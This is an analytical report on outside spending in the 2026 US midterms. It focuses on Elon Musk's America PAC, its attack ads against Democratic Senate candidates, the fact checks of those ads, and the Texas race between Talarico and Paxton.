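The payee's name was still useful because Davis found that Red Maverick was also the main direct mail supplier for Collins's own campaign. A shared supplier is legal and doesn't by itself make the mail coordinated. But the filing gave reporters a reason to ask about the relationship, which they would not have had from a spending total for the race.

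The payee field is less useful when the company named is only an intermediary, as Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleges in its complaint about American Mission and Think Big. A tracker would still get the right total from their reports, but it could not show who made or placed the ads.

### What the filings leave out

WIRED's source is a good record of what America PAC spent to support or oppose federal candidates, but that was only part of the PAC's work. For example, a tracker limited to independent expenditures would have missed almost all of the PAC's 2025 campaign in the Wisconsin Supreme Court race.

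The PAC's regular reports fill some of the gap. America PAC filed one on 15 July 2026 for the quarter that began on 1 April. These reports use a different form, which covers all money received and spent, including salaries, rent, software and legal fees, as well as cash in the bank and unpaid debts. The PAC files them too rarely for a daily tracker, and the overhead amounts usually can't be assigned to a race.

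The 24-hour and 48-hour reports also leave out ads that don't support or oppose a candidate, which probably include the PAC's registration ads. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Begins Pouring Money Into the Midterms* (2026) reported NBC News's findings about those ads on 28 August, five days before the PAC's first filing on candidates, so anyone relying only on the filings would have dated the start of the campaign too late.

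Even for candidate ads, a daily update can miss some spending to date, because a PAC need not report an ad before it appears or while its spending on the race is below the threshold. The American Political Action Committee did not report its two ads, dated 22 June, until 25 August. Each cost less than the threshold, which may explain the nine-week delay.

Some payments appear early instead. Martinez notes that America PAC's report of 2 September covered spending from 18 to 31 August but also listed two payments planned for 10 September. A chart by ad date would therefore have shown activity more than a week in the future, while a chart by filing date would have put all of it on 2 September.

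America PAC's totals rose so quickly once it started spending that an accurate article could be badly out of date within a month. The PAC filed a second report on 4 September, and The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site, counted nearly $2.9 million in reported spending for the week. The site found just over $24,000 for Arizona's 1st and 6th congressional districts. By the evening of 5 October, the running totals for those two districts came to nearly $700,000.

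### Counting ad purchases instead

Other organizations track the ads themselves. AdImpact, the firm behind the $173 million estimate for data center ads, collects records of ads that sponsors have bought or reserved and estimates costs where it lacks a price. This is possible partly because television stations must keep public files on political ad orders, including orders for ads on national issues. A nonprofit that reports nothing to the FEC can therefore still appear in a station's records.

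Reservations show where groups expect to spend in the coming weeks, which FEC filings cannot do. But buyers can cancel them or move the money to another state. The Wesleyan Media Project found that spending on ads for Republicans fell considerably in two states in late October, leaving the Democrats' side with 93 percent of the total in Georgia and 84 percent in North Carolina. A September forecast based on reservations could have missed that change.

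The Wesleyan project is an academic group that studies political advertising. Its tables combine spending by candidates, parties and outside groups, and break it down by the party each ad favors. They are better than WIRED's tracker for judging whether a candidate had more advertising than an opponent, because one PAC may be a small part of the total. But they can't be used to find what America PAC bought, since they give only one figure for each race.

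Google and Meta publish libraries of the political ads on their platforms. People can use them to watch an ad, see who paid for it and see its approximate cost and audience, often given as ranges. Koltai used Google's library to study the AI super PACs' videos. The libraries are the best way to find out what a "digital media" entry in an FEC report may refer to, but matching an entry to particular ads is difficult. One payment can cover many ads on several platforms, and it can include production costs and fees that never reach Google or Meta.

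| Method | What it counts | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| FEC filings, used by WIRED and Guardrails Action | Payments for or against federal candidates | Issue ads, state races and overhead |
| AdImpact | Ads that sponsors have bought or reserved | Mail, texts and canvassing |
| Wesleyan Media Project | Ad spending by all sponsors in a race, divided by party | Mail, texts and the details of individual payments |
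| Google and Meta libraries | Political ads on each company's platforms | Television, mail and ads on other sites |

In the United States, the political category in Google's ad library mainly covers ads that feature candidates, officeholders, parties or state ballot measures, while Meta's also includes ads on social issues. An ad that only praises data centers could therefore appear in Meta's political library but not in Google's, even if it ran on both platforms.

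### Three totals for Maine's Senate race

Different methods can give very different totals, as in the Maine Senate race, where the Democrat Troy Jackson beat Susan Collins. *Untangling the massive outside money web behind Susan Collins* (Shepherd, 2026) reported on 19 October that a network of super PACs and nonprofits had booked about $126 million in ads to re-elect her. *Maine Senate 2026* (PaidForPolitics, 2026), which uses FEC filings, counted $141.9 million in outside spending on the general election through 13 November. It put $52.9 million of that on Jackson's side, which leaves $89 million on Collins's.

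The count from FEC filings was $37 million lower, even though it covered almost four more weeks and such filings can include mail and texts as well as broadcast ads. The most likely reason is that some of the nonprofits' ads praised Collins or criticized her opponents without asking for a vote, so their sponsors did not report them as independent expenditures. Canceled bookings may also explain some of the difference.

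Wesleyan's figures for the same race add up to about $74 million from 28 September to 25 October. This is the smallest of the three totals because it covers only four weeks, even though it includes both sides and the candidates' own ads. The totals are compatible, but an article that mixed them could make outside spending for Collins appear to rise or fall by tens of millions of dollars when only the method had changed.

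America PAC's role in the race was small at first. The $170,000 in its August report equaled about 0.1 percent of the $126 million in ad bookings that Shepherd counted. America PAC also paid for mail, which a count of ad bookings would normally leave out.

### $7 billion or $11 billion

The same differences affect national totals. On 29 October, the Wesleyan project announced that ad spending for the 2026 cycle had passed $7 billion. Another tally had passed $11 billion by late October, a gap far too large to be an error in pricing.

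Part of the gap may come from ads that advertisers had reserved for the last days of the campaign. Wesleyan's Senate figures ended on 25 October, nine days before the election. In the two weeks before that date, advertisers spent $371 million on the Senate races in Ohio, Texas, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. At the same rate, those five races would add about $240 million by election day. Even if all other races together added several times as much, reservations would explain well under half of the gap.

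Most of the remaining difference probably comes from which contests and media each tally includes. The Wesleyan project has traditionally concentrated on races for president, Congress and governor. AdImpact's totals for a cycle also include lower state offices, local races and ballot measures, across television, radio, streaming and digital ads. This broader coverage can make a total billions of dollars higher even if both tallies count the same Senate ads.

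Both national totals cover advertising, so they leave out most of the cost of staff, canvassers and offices. America PAC's $121.5 million in spending from January to mid-October 2026 includes such costs, so dividing it by $7 billion or $11 billion would not give the PAC's share of national ad spending.

### Following the two operations

For America PAC, the methods complement each other fairly well. Its 24-hour and 48-hour reports give the date, supplier, purpose and target of each payment for or against a candidate. The regular reports add overhead and donors, and the ad libraries can show the wording and pictures of many digital ads. A reader could trace the $41,204.11 that America PAC paid IMGE and then look for ads about Dunlap from the same week. Mailed ads are harder to study because no public ad library collects them.

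The candidate side of Leading the Future's network leaves a similar record. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists two payments in June that name Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican. One was $101,980.44 for media placement and text messages, and the other was $118,636.11 for media placement and production. Together they equal the running total of $220,616.55, so these were American Mission's first reported payments in the race. Both went to Summit Ridge Media Group, a company with a private mailbox in Reno, Nevada. The report discloses the cost, date and candidate, but not who produced the ads or which stations ran them.

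No such record exists for Build American AI's data center campaign, because it consisted of issue ads. The best evidence is Donnelly and Takver's count of at least $5.1 million in ad orders, about a tenth of the group's $50 million in cash.

The other $45 million may have paid for digital ads, research, staff or campaigns in other states, or it may still have been in the bank on election day. Meta's ad library could narrow the estimate for some of the digital ads, but no public source covers the rest. The group's 2026 tax return, which it will file in 2027, should include a yearly total for advertising and the names of its highest-paid contractors, but the group will not have to break that total down by state or ad.

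## America PAC's attack ads in Senate races

America PAC's best-known ads in the 2026 Senate races attacked Democrats. In September the PAC focused on transgender issues. By election day it was also using AI-generated images and warning people in Michigan that if they did not vote, their neighbors would find out.

### How much of the money paid for attacks

Outside groups on both sides spent most of their money on attacks. Cameron (2026), in *Republicans spending $694M to stop Democrats in these 7 key Senate races*, added up the spending in FEC filings for seven close races in late October. Outside groups had spent $693.6 million against the Democrats and $245.4 million for the Republicans, so attacks made up 74 percent of the Republican side's spending. The share on the Democratic side was 76 percent.

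The table shows spending by all outside groups on the Republican side, not just America PAC. The Alaska and Iowa figures come from Semblen's *Alaska Senate 2026 ads* (2026) and *Iowa Senate 2026 ads* (2026), two pages on a site that analyzes political advertising. The other figures are Cameron's or are calculated from his totals.

| State | Against the Democrat | For the Republican | Share spent on attacks |
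|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $207.6 million | at least $92 million | at most 69% |
| Ohio | $168.5 million | – | – |
| Michigan | $127.8 million | – | – |
| Iowa | $76.9 million | $18.7 million | 80% |
| Maine | $63.3 million | $7.5 million | 89% |
| Alaska | $41.8 million | $11.5 million | 78% |
| All seven states, with Kansas | $693.6 million | $245.4 million | 74% |

Cameron does not give separate figures for spending in support of the Republicans in Ohio and Michigan. Subtracting the other states leaves at most about $115 million in support for those two and Kansas combined, so attacks made up roughly 70 percent or more of the money across the three states too. Kansas was the only one of the seven states where outside groups spent more against the Republican than against the Democrat.

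The Senate Leadership Fund spent the most on attacks in both races, with $48.2 million against Josh Turek in Iowa and $17.6 million against Mary Peltola in Alaska. Musk was also a major donor to that group, so he helped pay for attacks on the same candidates through two super PACs.

America PAC spent $58 million in the seven states by Cameron's count, including $33.7 million "supporting Paxton's campaign" in Texas. But *The Guardian* reported in late October that the PAC had spent about $61 million on the Texas race alone. Cameron may have counted only the payments labeled as supporting Republicans. If so, the PAC had spent roughly another $27 million against James Talarico, Paxton's opponent, and its total for the seven states was well above $58 million.

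On that reading, a little over half of the PAC's Texas money was labeled "support." But the labels can make a campaign look more positive than its ads were. A committee can split the cost of one message between two candidates, as America PAC appears to have done with digital ads in Alaska's 2024 House race. Its spending could then look evenly balanced between support and opposition even if the ads were almost entirely about the Democrat's faults.

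America PAC spent more than $90,000 of the $800,000 in its first filing on materials against Chris Pappas, a Democrat running for the Senate in New Hampshire, according to *Musk super PAC wades into US midterms*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Pappas had criticized Musk's work at DOGE and had not yet won his party's primary. His campaign manager, Rachel Petri, accused Republicans like Musk of "trying to buy this Senate seat for John Sununu", the former senator Pappas expected to face. Wheeler's *Here’s Where Elon Spent His First Burst Of Midterm Money*, however, described the full $800,000 as going "behind vulnerable Republicans".

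Ecarma (2026) wrote on election day, in *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop*, that America PAC had disclosed more than $171 million in spending and had targeted over 40 races in at least 17 states. He found that the PAC concentrated on attacking the Democratic Senate candidates in Texas, Ohio and Michigan. The $171 million matches the PAC's total spending from January 2025 to mid-October 2026, so it covers salaries, other overhead and the 2025 Wisconsin court race as well as attack ads.

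### Ads to make Republicans vote

America PAC's first large set of Senate ads appeared in early September. The PAC bought space online and on streaming services to attack four Democrats over transgender athletes, gender-transition care and related issues: Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Turek in Iowa, Talarico in Texas and Peltola in Alaska. *Musk's PAC goes big on trans attack ads* (Zapler, 2026) reports that the PAC wanted to get Republicans to the polls, not to win over undecided voters. This matched the plan Axios had reported in July.

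A poll of all voters is a poor test of a turnout ad, which only has to move people who already favor one side, so the choice of subject may be less strange than it seems from the polls. Voters' main concern was the economy, and people in both parties were angry about the war with Iran and the high prices that had come with it. Respondents to a Pew Research Center survey that Zapler cites showed little concern about transgender issues. But Republicans who were thinking of staying home may have been unhappy about prices themselves, and an ad about prices would have reminded them of that while their own party was in power.

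Republicans also had in mind Donald Trump's 2024 campaign ads built on the line "Kamala is for they/them", which many in the party believe did Kamala Harris great damage. Those ads attacked the party that held the White House, while America PAC used the theme in 2026 to defend the party in power.

America PAC's ad against Brown shows how it adapted the theme for turnout. Brown had lost his Senate seat in 2024 and was trying to return. According to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, the ad claimed that he "even backed taxpayer-funded sex changes on children" and added, "That's why we gave Brown a pink slip." It then reminded viewers to vote and urged them to defeat him "again". The "we" refers to people who voted against Brown in 2024, and little in the ad addressed undecided voters or former Brown supporters with second thoughts.

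Zapler quotes no one from America PAC on its reasons, so the wording of the ads is useful support for his account. The Daily Wire describes a broader aim, saying Trump had used the subject both to raise Republican turnout and to win over independents. The two aims can overlap because streaming ads reach everyone in a household, not only the Republican on the buyer's list.

Musk's views may have influenced the choice too. He is an outspoken critic of transgender policies and has an estranged transgender daughter. Other Republican groups had used the theme much less in that year's Senate ads, according to AdImpact data that Zapler cites. The Senate Leadership Fund, for example, attacked Peltola over a $340,000 salary from a lobbying firm and accused Turek of backing an amnesty for immigrants with criminal convictions.

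The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine, wrote that America PAC's early spending seemed to be almost entirely about transgender rights. That description fits its September ads against candidates but not the voter registration ads it ran in August. The Human Rights Campaign, a large LGBTQ civil rights organization, condemned the new ads on the day they began. In *Elon Musk Back to Meddling in American Elections*, Sarmiento accused Musk of "scapegoating LGBTQ+ Americans to distract voters from the cuts he made", a reference to his time at DOGE.

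### The fact check of the September ads

Popular Information, a newsletter that has been highly critical of Musk, checked the ads that America PAC ran between 5 and 21 September. By then the PAC had added a fifth target, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026) estimated in *The lie dominating Musk's 2026 political ads* that the ads cost about $1 million, with more than half of that spent in Texas.

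America PAC accused all five candidates of supporting taxpayer-funded "sex changes" for children. The votes and quotations the PAC used did not establish all three elements of that accusation (support for surgery, for minors, at public expense) for any of the five.

#### Turek's vote in Iowa

The PAC's evidence against Turek was a vote he cast in 2025 as a state representative. He opposed House File 1049, a bill to fund Iowa's health and veterans departments. One provision prohibited the state from using Medicaid money to pay for "sex reassignment surgery or associated procedures".

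Turek did vote against a bill that restricted public funding for surgery, but the provision did not mention minors. Iowa had already banned these operations for children, so the provision could affect only adults, who were not the subject of the ad. A legislator can also have many reasons to oppose the budget of two departments, so the vote is weak evidence of Turek's opinion on a single clause. His spokesperson told PolitiFact in June that he did not support the surgeries, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's massive Senate ad blitz caught doctoring quotes and twisting votes* (2026), a summary of the fact check.

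#### Brown's interview in Ohio

The case against Brown was based on a 2023 interview. JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, had sponsored a bill that would have made it a felony to provide minors with gender-affirming care, including surgery. When an interviewer asked Brown about the bill, he said decisions about a child's health care "are between them, their parents, their families and their doctors". The bill went to a committee and never received a vote.

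Brown's answer suggests that he did not want to make such care a crime, which a voter who favored a ban could reasonably hold against him. But he said nothing about who should pay for it, so the claim of taxpayer funding had no basis in the interview.

Legum and colleagues conclude that none of the five candidates supports surgery for minors. For Brown, this goes somewhat further than the quotation they give, in which Brown leaves the decision to families and doctors, neither supporting nor opposing a particular operation.

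#### The edited interview and the other votes

In Michigan, America PAC ran an ad that edited an argument between El-Sayed and the Fox News host Jesse Watters so that El-Sayed appeared to tell parents worried about the surgeries to "move on". In the original, he was speaking to Watters. According to Raw Story, he also said that the government "shouldn't tell you what kind of healthcare you should have" and added, "I'm not advocating anything."

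The edited clip is the most serious of the findings because viewers would have had no sign that anything was missing, whereas someone who doubts an ad about a vote can look up the bill. El-Sayed's actual answer was close to Brown's, and the PAC could have criticized it without editing it.

The Alaska ad cited Peltola's 2024 vote on a support program for military families. The program provides no medical procedures, so it could not have paid for surgery. In Texas, the PAC relied on Talarico's vote against a wider ban on care for minors, although he had backed an amendment limited to surgery.

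America PAC's September ads cost $1 million, less than 2 percent of even the lower estimate of its spending in the seven states by late October, so the fact check cannot show how accurate the rest of its advertising was. The PAC did not immediately respond when Ecarma asked about its later ads.

### AI-generated images

By election day, America PAC was using generative AI in ads for both House and Senate races. One Facebook ad targeted Manny Rutinel, the Democratic nominee in a competitive House race in Colorado. It showed Rutinel holding a sign labeling him a "Radical", next to a scowling Bernie Sanders and a Soviet hammer and sickle. The PAC stated in fine print near the bottom that it had edited the image to show "speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful".

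The wording closely follows the notice in House Bill 24-1147, a 2024 Colorado law on deepfakes of candidates. The law requires advertisers to put such a notice on manipulated images, audio and video in the weeks before an election, which is probably why the Rutinel ad has one.

Ecarma describes ads like this one as acknowledging an "intent to deceive voters". If the wording came from state law, however, it shows only that the PAC was trying to comply. The picture was also so crude that few people would have mistaken it for a photograph. The edited El-Sayed interview was more likely to mislead, because it showed a real person speaking in his own voice.

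In Pennsylvania, America PAC used nearly the same AI-generated video against two Democratic House candidates, Bob Brooks and Janelle Stelson. It showed looted and boarded-up businesses, a gray sky and a child's teddy bear under piles of trash, while a narrator warned about what would happen if voters "let a socialist America become a reality". The video blamed "open borders" for part of the damage, although the platform of Brooks, a retired firefighter, included a promise to "Secure the border". This video carried a shorter notice, "Generated with synthetic media", which disclosed how the PAC had made the footage but not whether any of it was true.

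The PAC made an AI-generated football ad for Michigan's Senate race. A Black player in a communist-themed uniform runs toward an undefended end zone while a white player on team "America" relaxes in a recliner. In the caption, the PAC warned that "the socialists are running up the score" and that America must not lose to El-Sayed. The man in the recliner represents Republicans who do not vote, so this was a turnout ad like the September ones, but about socialism instead of transgender issues.

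Ecarma argues that AI helped America PAC reach dozens of races by making ads quickly and for less than designers or film crews would charge. The PAC's use of one video against two candidates fits that explanation. But he gives no figures for the savings, and producing a short online ad usually costs much less than paying to show it to millions of people. AI probably affected the number of versions the PAC could make more than it affected the total budget.

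The conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity used an AI-generated attack ad in these races before America PAC did. The video showed Talarico appearing to sing a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*, and it had received millions of views by June, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026).

### Pressure to vote

In several Michigan ads, America PAC tried to make people uncomfortable about not voting. The narrator of one Facebook ad said, "You haven't voted yet. We know," and warned that "your neighbors will know that you didn't vote to stop Abdul El-Sayed".

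The threat was partly true but misleading. Michigan's public records show whether a person has voted, so a neighbor could look it up. But ballots are secret, so the records don't show which candidate a voter chose, and they don't distinguish Democrats who stayed home from Republicans who did.

"We know" could be accurate only if the PAC showed the ad to people it had checked against the state's list of returned ballots. It may have been able to, since its registration ads in August targeted specific lists of people in Michigan and two other states. Even then, some viewers would have voted after the PAC last updated its list.

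A Pennsylvania ad appealed to fear of change rather than embarrassment. "You love your neighborhood," a narrator said. "But if you don't vote, you might not recognize it anymore." Pictures of a pleasant small town gave way to dark, grainy footage of Black men in hoodies and a protester in a Palestinian keffiyeh. Ecarma calls the ad racist. The footage did not show these people doing anything wrong, so the ad's argument depended on viewers seeing them as a threat.

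Musk used similar language on X the Friday before the election, writing that Democrats would "execute their plan to end democracy in America" if they won control.

These examples are all online ads. America PAC also sent mail and text messages, but its filings do not include their wording.

### The Senate results

Democrats won control of the Senate and the House. Republicans had held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so Democrats needed a net gain of four for a majority. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) lists seven seats that Democrats took from Republicans: Texas, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio and South Carolina.

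Five of the seven gains were in states on Cameron's list, where America PAC had spent to help the Republican. In Iowa, Turek beat Ashley Hinson for a Republican-held seat. The outside money in that race was less one-sided than in Maine or Texas. By late October, groups on Turek's side had reported $107.5 million, compared with $95.6 million on Hinson's.

In Maine, Troy Jackson defeated Susan Collins even though outside groups had spent nearly twice as much against him as against her. Collins had conceded by the next day. According to a headline accompanying *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026), her loss might leave the Republican Party with no members of Congress from New England for the first time since the 1850s. That would also require Sununu to lose to Pappas in New Hampshire.

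Democrats already held the seats in New Hampshire and Michigan, so victories there would not count as gains. Alaska was not on Mesa's list, but the state accepted mail ballots sent by election day until 13 November. The Democratic majority did not depend on any of these three races, because the seven gains would have given Democrats 52 seats even if they had lost both New Hampshire and Michigan.

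## America PAC's spending against James Talarico in Texas

America PAC spent more on the Texas Senate race than on any other contest in 2026. Its reported total there grew from about $247,000 at the start of September to about $61 million by late October. The PAC supported Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, and attacked James Talarico, a Democratic state representative from the Austin area. Elon Musk, who funds America PAC, put a larger sum into the race through other super PACs.

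### Why Republicans had to defend Texas

Texas had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988, and Donald Trump carried the state by nearly 14 points in 2024. Democrats came closest in 2018, when Beto O'Rourke lost to Senator Ted Cruz by 2.6 points. According to *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026), Democrats argued that the growing suburbs of Dallas, Houston and Austin were reducing the Republican advantage, but they kept losing statewide.

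Paxton's nomination made the seat harder to hold. PBS reported that he beat the incumbent, Senator John Cornyn, in a May 2026 primary runoff with the help of Trump's endorsement. The Republican-led Texas House had impeached Paxton in 2023 on charges including bribery, but the state Senate acquitted him. Talarico's campaign brought up the impeachment in its ads and called Paxton the "most corrupt politician in Texas".

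Talarico, 37, is a former teacher and a seminary student who often quotes Scripture. Radcliffe credits him with attracting some moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton. She wrote after Talarico won, so hindsight may have influenced her explanation, but polls in August already gave him a narrow lead. Public anger over the economy and the war with Iran was also hurting Republicans across the country.

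### Talarico's head start and the Republican response

For most of August, Talarico faced almost no competing advertising on television. He had raised $72 million for the election and Paxton had raised $16.8 million, according to Hammann (2026) in *Elon Musk super PAC starts spending to boost Ken Paxton in Texas*. CNN's Schouten and Svitek reported in *Musk has started spending money to help Ken Paxton* that Texas Republicans had waited anxiously for months for national groups to close the gap.

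National groups had reason to hesitate to spend in Texas, because advertising there is very expensive and money spent on Paxton could not help Republicans in Maine or North Carolina. In late August, Musk's team approached Republicans about the "train wreck" they all expected in Texas, according to *Inside Elon Musk's massive Texas rescue mission* (Isenstadt, 2026).

Several Republican groups began attacking Talarico on television at about the same time. Most of their ads concerned his vote against a 2025 law that stops people and organizations tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from buying land in Texas. A super PAC associated with Cruz also became more active.

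Talarico's allies were advertising too. On 25 August, Lone Star Rising PAC, a group of wealthy donors, started an ad campaign of at least $1 million against Paxton on digital and streaming platforms, according to Washington Examiner's *Talarico slams Paxton for corruption* (2026). Another super PAC, Moment of Truth, had announced in June that it aimed to spend $62 million, much of it on drawing attention to Paxton's controversies. Campaign operatives from both parties set it up to win over Republican voters, Guo (2026) reported in *New pro-Talarico super PAC courts GOP voters in Senate race*.

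The largest Republican sums arrived in September. ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026) traces the money through two sets of filings. On 9 September, Musk gave $75 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which sent the same amount the next day to Texas PAC, a weeks-old group that existed to support Paxton. Musk gave the fund another $83 million on 23 September, and it passed that on within a day. The fund could therefore back Paxton without spending less on its other candidates.

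The route also made Musk's role hard to see, because Texas PAC's report lists the Senate Leadership Fund as the source of the $158 million. Musk appears only in the fund's own report. News organizations connected the two reports in mid-October, a few days before early voting began on 19 October. By then, Texas PAC had been able to spend his money for about a month.

In September, MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, made its first purchase of the general election, $10 million of streaming television and digital ads. Half the money paid for positive ads about Paxton and half for attacks on Talarico, according to The Texas Tribune. By mid-October, Isenstadt reported that Musk's intervention had given Paxton's "sleepy campaign new life".

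### America PAC's spending from August to October

America PAC's first payments in Texas were small by comparison, totaling $247,595, or little more than a cent for each registered voter in the state. Most of the payments were dated 20 August, a few days before the Republican television ads started, and the PAC reported all of them on 2 September.

The table shows how the total grew. The figure for 11 September is from WBAP's *Musk-Backed PAC Adds $2.4M To Paxton Fight As GOP Spending Tops $12M* (2026), and the next is from The Texas Tribune. The figure for 21 September is from The Stochastic Parrot's *Musk's Money Is Back in Texas, Quieter This Time* (2026), an AI-written roundup of news coverage. It is a weaker source than the others, but its figure of $2.6 million for 12 September is consistent with WBAP's figure for the day before. The late October total is from *The Guardian*.

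| Date in 2026 | Reported spending | What the amount includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | $247,595 | For Paxton and against Talarico |
| 11 September | nearly $2.4 million | For Paxton and against Talarico |
| Mid-September | $1.4 million | Against Talarico only |
| 21 September | $5.2 million | For Paxton and against Talarico |
| Around early October | more than $9.4 million | Against Talarico only |
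| Late October | about $61 million | For Paxton and against Talarico |

The $9.4 million figure probably dates from the first days of October. It must be later than 21 September, when the PAC had spent only $5.2 million on the whole race. It is unlikely to cover digital ads alone, because the PAC's spending against Talarico already included printing in September, and its filings also list payments for mailers and texts.

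The PAC spent about $250,000 in August. In the early filings, it spent about as much for Paxton as against Talarico. If that pattern held, $9.4 million in attacks would mean a total of around $19 million by early October, nearly all of it spent in September. That leaves more than $40 million for October. The September and October estimates could each be off by several million dollars, but over 90 percent of the $61 million clearly came after 21 September.

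If Cameron counted only support for Paxton, the PAC had spent about $27 million attacking Talarico by late October. It could still spend more in the last days of the campaign, so its final total for the race was probably higher than $61 million.

### How much went to digital ads, mail and texts

America PAC's earliest spending all went to printing, but by mid-September it was also paying for digital media. Legum and colleagues estimated that its ads about transgender issues, which began in four states, had cost about $1 million by 21 September, with more than half spent in Texas. The PAC's total for the Texas race grew by about $5 million between 2 and 21 September, so those ads may have accounted for only about a tenth of the increase. The rest could have bought other digital ads, mail or texts.

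The published totals for October do not break down spending by medium. An online ad campaign and a mass mailing could each cost millions of dollars in a state the size of Texas, but $40 million in a month is a lot for both combined. America PAC had also planned to send out canvassers. Groups report canvassers' wages as independent expenditures when the canvassers ask people to vote for or against a candidate, so the October total may include a large canvassing operation, and the $61 million was not necessarily all spent on advertising.

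### Attack ads for Paxton's own voters

America PAC's September ads used the same transgender theme against Talarico as against Democrats in other states. The PAC also attacked him on X, which Musk owns, posting about him four times in the first four days of September. It accused him of "running from his radical past" and posing as a moderate "to trick Texas voters into electing him." Ordinary posts on X are free, so they would not add to the spending totals.

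The PAC aimed its ads at Trump voters who might otherwise stay home. These voters mattered more to Paxton than to Republican candidates in most other states. Republicans outnumber Democrats in Texas, so a Republican should win if his party's voters turn out. But Paxton had just beaten the incumbent Republican senator, John Cornyn, in a runoff, and some of Cornyn's supporters had reason to stay home. The attacks on Talarico gave them a reason to vote even if they disliked Paxton.

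America PAC wanted Republicans with doubts about Paxton to vote against Talarico, while Moment of Truth PAC wanted them to vote for him.

Other groups chose subjects with wider appeal. MAGA Inc. focused on taxes at a time when many voters were worried about inflation, and one Texas PAC ad promoted Paxton's record as a prosecutor of "predators, traffickers, violent criminals". Over several days, Citizens for Sanity, the conservative nonprofit behind the parody song about Talarico, posted six AI-generated ads mocking him. In one, according to PolitiFact, he appeared as a disheveled street preacher wearing a sign that read "God is nonbinary." America PAC did not make these videos, but their theme was similar to that of its September ads.

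### Talarico's record on gender care and taxes

America PAC claimed that Talarico supported taxpayer-funded "sex changes" for children, citing his vote against a state ban on gender-transition care for minors, almost certainly Senate Bill 14 of 2023. That law covers puberty blockers, hormones and surgery, and it also bars public funding for them.

The PAC's claim had more basis here than in Iowa, because Talarico did oppose a law that dealt with minors, surgery and public funding. But he had also backed an amendment to limit the ban to surgery, and a legislator who wanted the state to pay for operations on children would be unlikely to vote to keep a ban on those operations. The PAC could accurately have said that he opposed banning hormones and puberty blockers for minors. Many of the Republicans it was trying to reach would have objected to that position too.

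MAGA Inc.'s claim about taxes had a similar weakness. PBS reported that the ads presented Talarico, who favors higher taxes on wealthy households, as someone who would raise taxes more broadly. According to Semblen's *Texas Senate 2026* (2026), his website calls for higher taxes on billionaires and corporations to pay for tax cuts for working families and small businesses. He also wanted to expand the Child Tax Credit and repeal Trump's tariffs. A critic could predict that companies would pass a higher corporate tax on to customers or workers, but Talarico did not propose that.

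Some of these proposals would affect Musk personally, so he had more at stake in the race than the party balance in the Senate. Talarico wanted to tax companies whose top executives earn more than 250 times as much as their median worker. He also wanted to close the "buy, borrow, die" loophole, which lets rich people borrow against their shares instead of selling them and paying tax. "We should tax trillionaires out of existence," he said. Musk is the only person widely described as one. None of this proves why Musk spent so much in Texas, which is also his home state.

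### America PAC's share of the money

Semblen's tally of FEC reports, updated on 29 October, gives the fullest picture of the race five days before the vote.

| | Talarico | Paxton |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by the campaign, to 14 October | $146.3 million | $22.3 million |
| Outside spending in support | $35.6 million | $95.0 million |
| Outside spending against | $220.9 million | $98.7 million |

Cameron's separate count, also from late October, is close to this. The campaign figures are less consistent with other reports. ABC News reported that Paxton raised $18 million from July to September, which is hard to reconcile with Hammann's figures of $16.8 million for the period before that and only $22.3 million in total. The higher figures probably include money from committees that raise funds for several recipients. Talarico's figures are consistent with one another. He raised $64 million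 in the same quarter, a record for a Senate race.

America PAC had spent an estimated $27 million against Talarico by late October, about 12 percent of the $220.9 million in outside spending against him by the end of the month. Its $9.4 million figure would be only about 4 percent of that total, but it dates from around the start of October and so understates the PAC's share. Texas PAC had spent much more against Talarico, $112.2 million, or just over half of the total.

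Musk's own share was even larger, because his gifts to the Senate Leadership Fund equaled the amount it had sent to Texas PAC. Together, Texas PAC and America PAC paid for about 63 percent of the outside spending against Talarico. Musk had also given $10 million to another super PAC that supported Paxton. If all three groups spent what he gave them for the race, he supplied about $229 million.

Outside groups spent $315.9 million supporting Paxton or opposing Talarico, more than twice the $134.3 million spent on the other side. Talarico's campaign made up much of the difference by raising more than Paxton's. Including campaign fundraising, Paxton's side had $338 million and Talarico's had $281 million. Campaign money also buys more television ads, because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest advertising rates in the 60 days before a general election, while super PACs pay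 whatever the station charges. The gap in how many ads each side could buy was therefore smaller than the gap in dollars, and Talarico's side may even have been ahead.

### "Texas is not for sale"

Talarico's campaign answered Musk with a new ad on 22 October. Political Wire's *James Talarico Campaign Ad Targets Elon Musk* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that describes it as part of a continuing feud between the two men. The campaign's post introducing the ad, reproduced in *Talarico on Musk's Money Dump* (Corky, 2026), asked people whether they had seen the attack ads against Talarico and said, "Elon Musk paid for nearly all of them." It added that if Musk dragged Paxton across the finish line, Paxton would "owe him everything", and ended with "Elon Musk: Texas is not for sale."

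The campaign's claim about who paid was an exaggeration. Musk was by far the largest funder of the attacks, but the two super PACs funded mainly by him accounted for less than two-thirds of the spending. MAGA Inc. and the group linked to Cruz also bought ads. The campaign could accurately have said "most of them". Its claim would also have been closer to the truth if it meant only Texas PAC's ads, which may have made up a greater share of what people saw on television.

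The ad shifted attention from Talarico's votes to Musk's money and did not address the charge about surgery for children, which few viewers could have checked. The omission may have been deliberate, since a denial would have repeated the accusation to people who had never heard it. Musk was also an easier target than the super PACs, whose names meant little to most Texans.

### Talarico's victory

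*Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Talarico won on 3 November and became the first Democrat in 38 years to win a Senate election in Texas. Cobler described the race as the year's most expensive Senate contest. News organizations had called the result by about 10 p.m. in Texas, three hours after most polling places closed.

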